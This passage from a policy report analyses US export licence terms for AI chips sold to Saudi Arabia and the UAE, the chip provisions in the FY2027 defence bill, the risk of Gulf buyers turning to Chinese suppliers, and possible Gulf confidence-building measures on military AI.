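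- *What counts as military.* An applicant under the China rule certifies that existing military end-use controls don't prohibit the deal. The same certificate would be empty for Saudi Arabia, which those controls don't cover, so the licence would have to write the definition in.
- *When the buyer reports.* The list of remote users comes with the application. Cloud customers change all the time, so Humain would have to update the list, perhaps every quarter.
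- *How small a customer counts.* The remote-access rule of November 2026 sets its threshold at about 200 GB300s, which is above the 180 or so chips that the smaller staff system needs. A threshold of one rack, or 72 chips, would catch it. At most 486 customers could rent that much of Humain's 35,000 chips at once, few enough for an auditor to check. The licence should add up accounts that belong to the same body, or a ministry could open five small ones.

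The China rule also relies on the buyer to screen its customers. This is a weakness in China, and it would also be a weakness in Riyadh, where the state owns the company doing the screening and would be the customer that company had to refuse. An outside auditor with access to payment and usage records would help more than a longer questionnaire. A government could accept this more easily because the auditor would not need to read anyone's prompts.

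For the UAE, the same terms could only be voluntary or part of a separate agreement, because the government and G42 no longer apply for licences. BIS could ask for these terms in April 2027, when G42's approval will expire unless BIS extends it.

### What the defence bill would change

Congress is about to vote on the largest change to chip export rules in years, and almost all of it concerns China. On 8 December 2026, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which Rogers (2026) introduced in the House as the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It contains versions of three chip bills: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. According to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), the House could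 vote within days. The Senate would then have to pass the bill and the president sign it.

The chip measure is likely to pass, but this is not certain. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got negotiators to drop an earlier chip measure (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) attributes lawmakers' support this time to new criticism in both parties of Huang and of Nvidia's compliance with export law.

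Shepardson and Freifeld report that the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, require Commerce to license remote access to AI chips, and give Congress power over advanced chip exports. The drafts the sponsors offered in the House in June show how such provisions could reach the Gulf, though negotiators have since changed some of the terms. For example, the June clause on the most powerful chips required BIS to refuse every licence and set no end date.

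#### AI OVERWATCH

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), a June draft, would require licences for sales to "countries of concern", which are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and any other embargoed country that the Secretary of State adds. Congress would see each proposed licence at least 30 days before approval and could block it by joint resolution. No Gulf state that is buying American chips is on the list, so Congress would gain no new power over a sale to Humain. The draft would, however, cover the Gulf subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as BIS's existing rule does.

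Mast's draft also contains a strict test of military use. Before approving a licence, officials must certify that the user "has not, does not, and will not" support a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and explain how the licence conditions support that judgement. This test would not apply if Humain rented its chips to the Saudi air force, but Congress could write a similar one for Gulf armed forces.

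Another clause would loosen control over chip exports to the Gulf by letting "trusted" American companies export AI chips without a licence to most of the world, as long as they or their subsidiaries continued to own and control the chips. To qualify, a company would have to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, meet security and customer-screening standards, and submit to annual audits or attestations. Owners from countries of concern could hold at most 10 per cent of the company. Humain's shares in SpaceX would not count towards that limit.

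If this clause is in the final law, Amazon could probably install GB300s in Riyadh without the licence it appears to need now. BIS would lose the chance to ban military customers as a condition of each export. The clause requires BIS to set screening standards but doesn't mention Gulf armed forces, so any limit on them would depend on how BIS wrote the standards and on Amazon's own terms. A supporter quoted in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* praised the bill for pairing oversight with "faster exports to trusted allies".

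For now, the UAE would not be one of those allies. Under the draft, BIS would consider extending the exemption to "allied countries", defined as those in Country Group A on 1 January 2026. The UAE did not join that group until July. The U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act*, as introduced in the Senate, uses the same date. Israel was probably on the January list, so the definition would favor it over the UAE in at least this respect.

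#### Chip Security and MATCH

The Chip Security Act has the widest reach in the Gulf. The June draft by Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, covers AI data-centre chips exported to any foreign country, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a way to detect whether chips had been illegally diverted to "destinations of concern". Site audits, location checks and an American operator's written confirmation that all its chips are accounted for would each meet the requirement. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions, and could waive them if foreign chips outside the rules were hurting American companies and other legal powers hadn't solved the problem.

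These checks would not detect military use inside an approved building. The draft doesn't require a remote kill switch or a lock that stops a chip from working outside its permitted area, so Washington would not gain a way to turn off an ally's chips.

It would, however, let Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. That record could show whether the Emirati defence ministry had bought its own racks. But if "end user" keeps its usual meaning in export law, the entry for a rented chip would list Humain rather than the customer. The record would be much more useful if one line were added to the regulations requiring the name of any tenant that holds a whole rack or more.

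Faisal reports that Nvidia will require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American audits. Humain and Core42 may be neoclouds. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock in November that he expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but pay more attention to end-use checks.

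The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, not chips bound for the Gulf, and would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to sell fewer of those machines to China. Negotiators softened it, but Chris McGuire, a White House official under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would still stop exports of several critical tools. Its effect on the Gulf would be indirect. If China can make fewer AI chips, it will have fewer to offer Abu Dhabi and Riyadh.

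### Would strict terms push buyers to China?

Opponents of conditions argue that a Gulf government that finds American terms humiliating will buy from Huawei, and Washington would then lose the sale, the buyer's promises and any visibility into the data centre. The threat has some basis, since Chinese equipment is cheaper and usually comes without conditions on military use, and Gulf governments already buy Chinese technology. Lawfare noted in 2025 that Abu Dhabi's public-services platform ran on Tencent's cloud and that Huawei was helping the Saudi government to build a data platform.

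China would struggle to replace American chips on the scale that the Gulf wants. Lawfare described Chinese producers as limited in volume and quality because export controls keep them from buying the best chipmaking tools. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for customers in China. Washington has promised Qatar alone 300,000 chips through 2028, and most American chips are considerably faster. Chinese output has probably grown since Kessler spoke, but demand still seems to exceed it. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in its latest quarter from older chips it is allowed to sell in China, and Huang told senators in December that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips there. Chinese companies would have little reason to risk buying smuggled chips if they could get enough good ones at home.

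Gulf companies have also publicly chosen American chips. G42 promised to drop Chinese hardware, and Humain separated its Blackwell chips from Huawei systems. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the G42 and Humain deals rest on agreements between governments, so a single unwelcome licence condition would be unlikely to end them. These statements come from people who wanted American chips or study the deals. A government could still change its mind, but it would put a multibillion-dollar campus at risk.

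The objection is much stronger for small military systems. If a Chinese chip did a tenth of a GB300's work, a force would need about 7,000 of them to replace the 700-chip staff system. That is 3.5 per cent of Kessler's ceiling for Huawei in 2025, and China could fill the order if it saw a political benefit. A Saudi general who could not rent from Humain might therefore buy a Chinese system for a military base while Humain kept its American chips.

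Washington can attach many conditions to a civilian data centre, such as audits, customer lists and the exclusion of Chinese tenants, without much risk of losing the buyer. A total ban on military use is riskier, because a Gulf force could turn to a Chinese supplier, which might then learn how the force plans. If the United States wants to know what an ally's military staff system does, it may learn more by supplying a separate military site, with conditions on onward transfer and investigations of civilian harm.

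### Limits that all sides could accept

American licence terms bind only the buyers of American chips, so they would not restrain Iran, which can download open models and has attacked its neighbours without such chips. Gulf governments might accept some limits more readily if their rivals and allies accepted them too.

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which isn't legally binding. Governments that endorse it agree, among other things, to review new AI weapons under the law of war, have senior officials oversee the most serious uses, test systems properly and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. By late 2024 more than 50 states had endorsed it, including Bahrain and Israel but not the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

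The declaration suits the aim of making the UAE stronger but more careful. Abu Dhabi could endorse it without giving up any chips or letting foreigners into a headquarters. Because the declaration doesn't provide for inspectors, Washington would have to look for outward signs of compliance, such as a published policy, a named official responsible for AI targeting and prompt investigations when a strike goes wrong. American officials could ask for all three in return for extending G42's approval.

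Negotiations at the United Nations may produce rules on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human action. After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing the rules. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Even a strong treaty might not cover most of what a data centre does. Software that proposes 500 targets for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon on the usual definition, even if the officer has only ten seconds to review each target, which is too short for a real decision.

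Gulf states could agree on smaller measures among themselves much sooner. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 agreed on rules to stop their navies from provoking each other at sea. Neither agreement required the two sides to trust each other's intentions. A Gulf version might start with advance notice of large drone exercises. If the Emirati navy tested 200 unmanned boats near Saudi waters and Saudi software flagged them as an attack, a Saudi duty officer who already had the exercise dates could call Abu Dhabi before anyone fired.

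Governments could also tell one another which data centres do no military work. That would be safer than announcing the military ones, which would give Iran a list of targets, but falsely listing one centre as non-military would endanger all the centres listed correctly. Iran would have little reason to believe an Emirati list without inspections, and the UAE would not want Iranian inspectors. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are better placed to start exchanging lists with each other, since their officials already meet and Iran has attacked both countries.

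Advance notice might also have helped at Mukalla in December 2025, when Saudi Arabia and the UAE disagreed about what an Emirati shipment contained. A cargo list and an agreed inspection could have tested the Saudi claim before aircraft bombed the port. But neither a list nor a telephone line would have helped if Saudi Arabia had already decided to strike.
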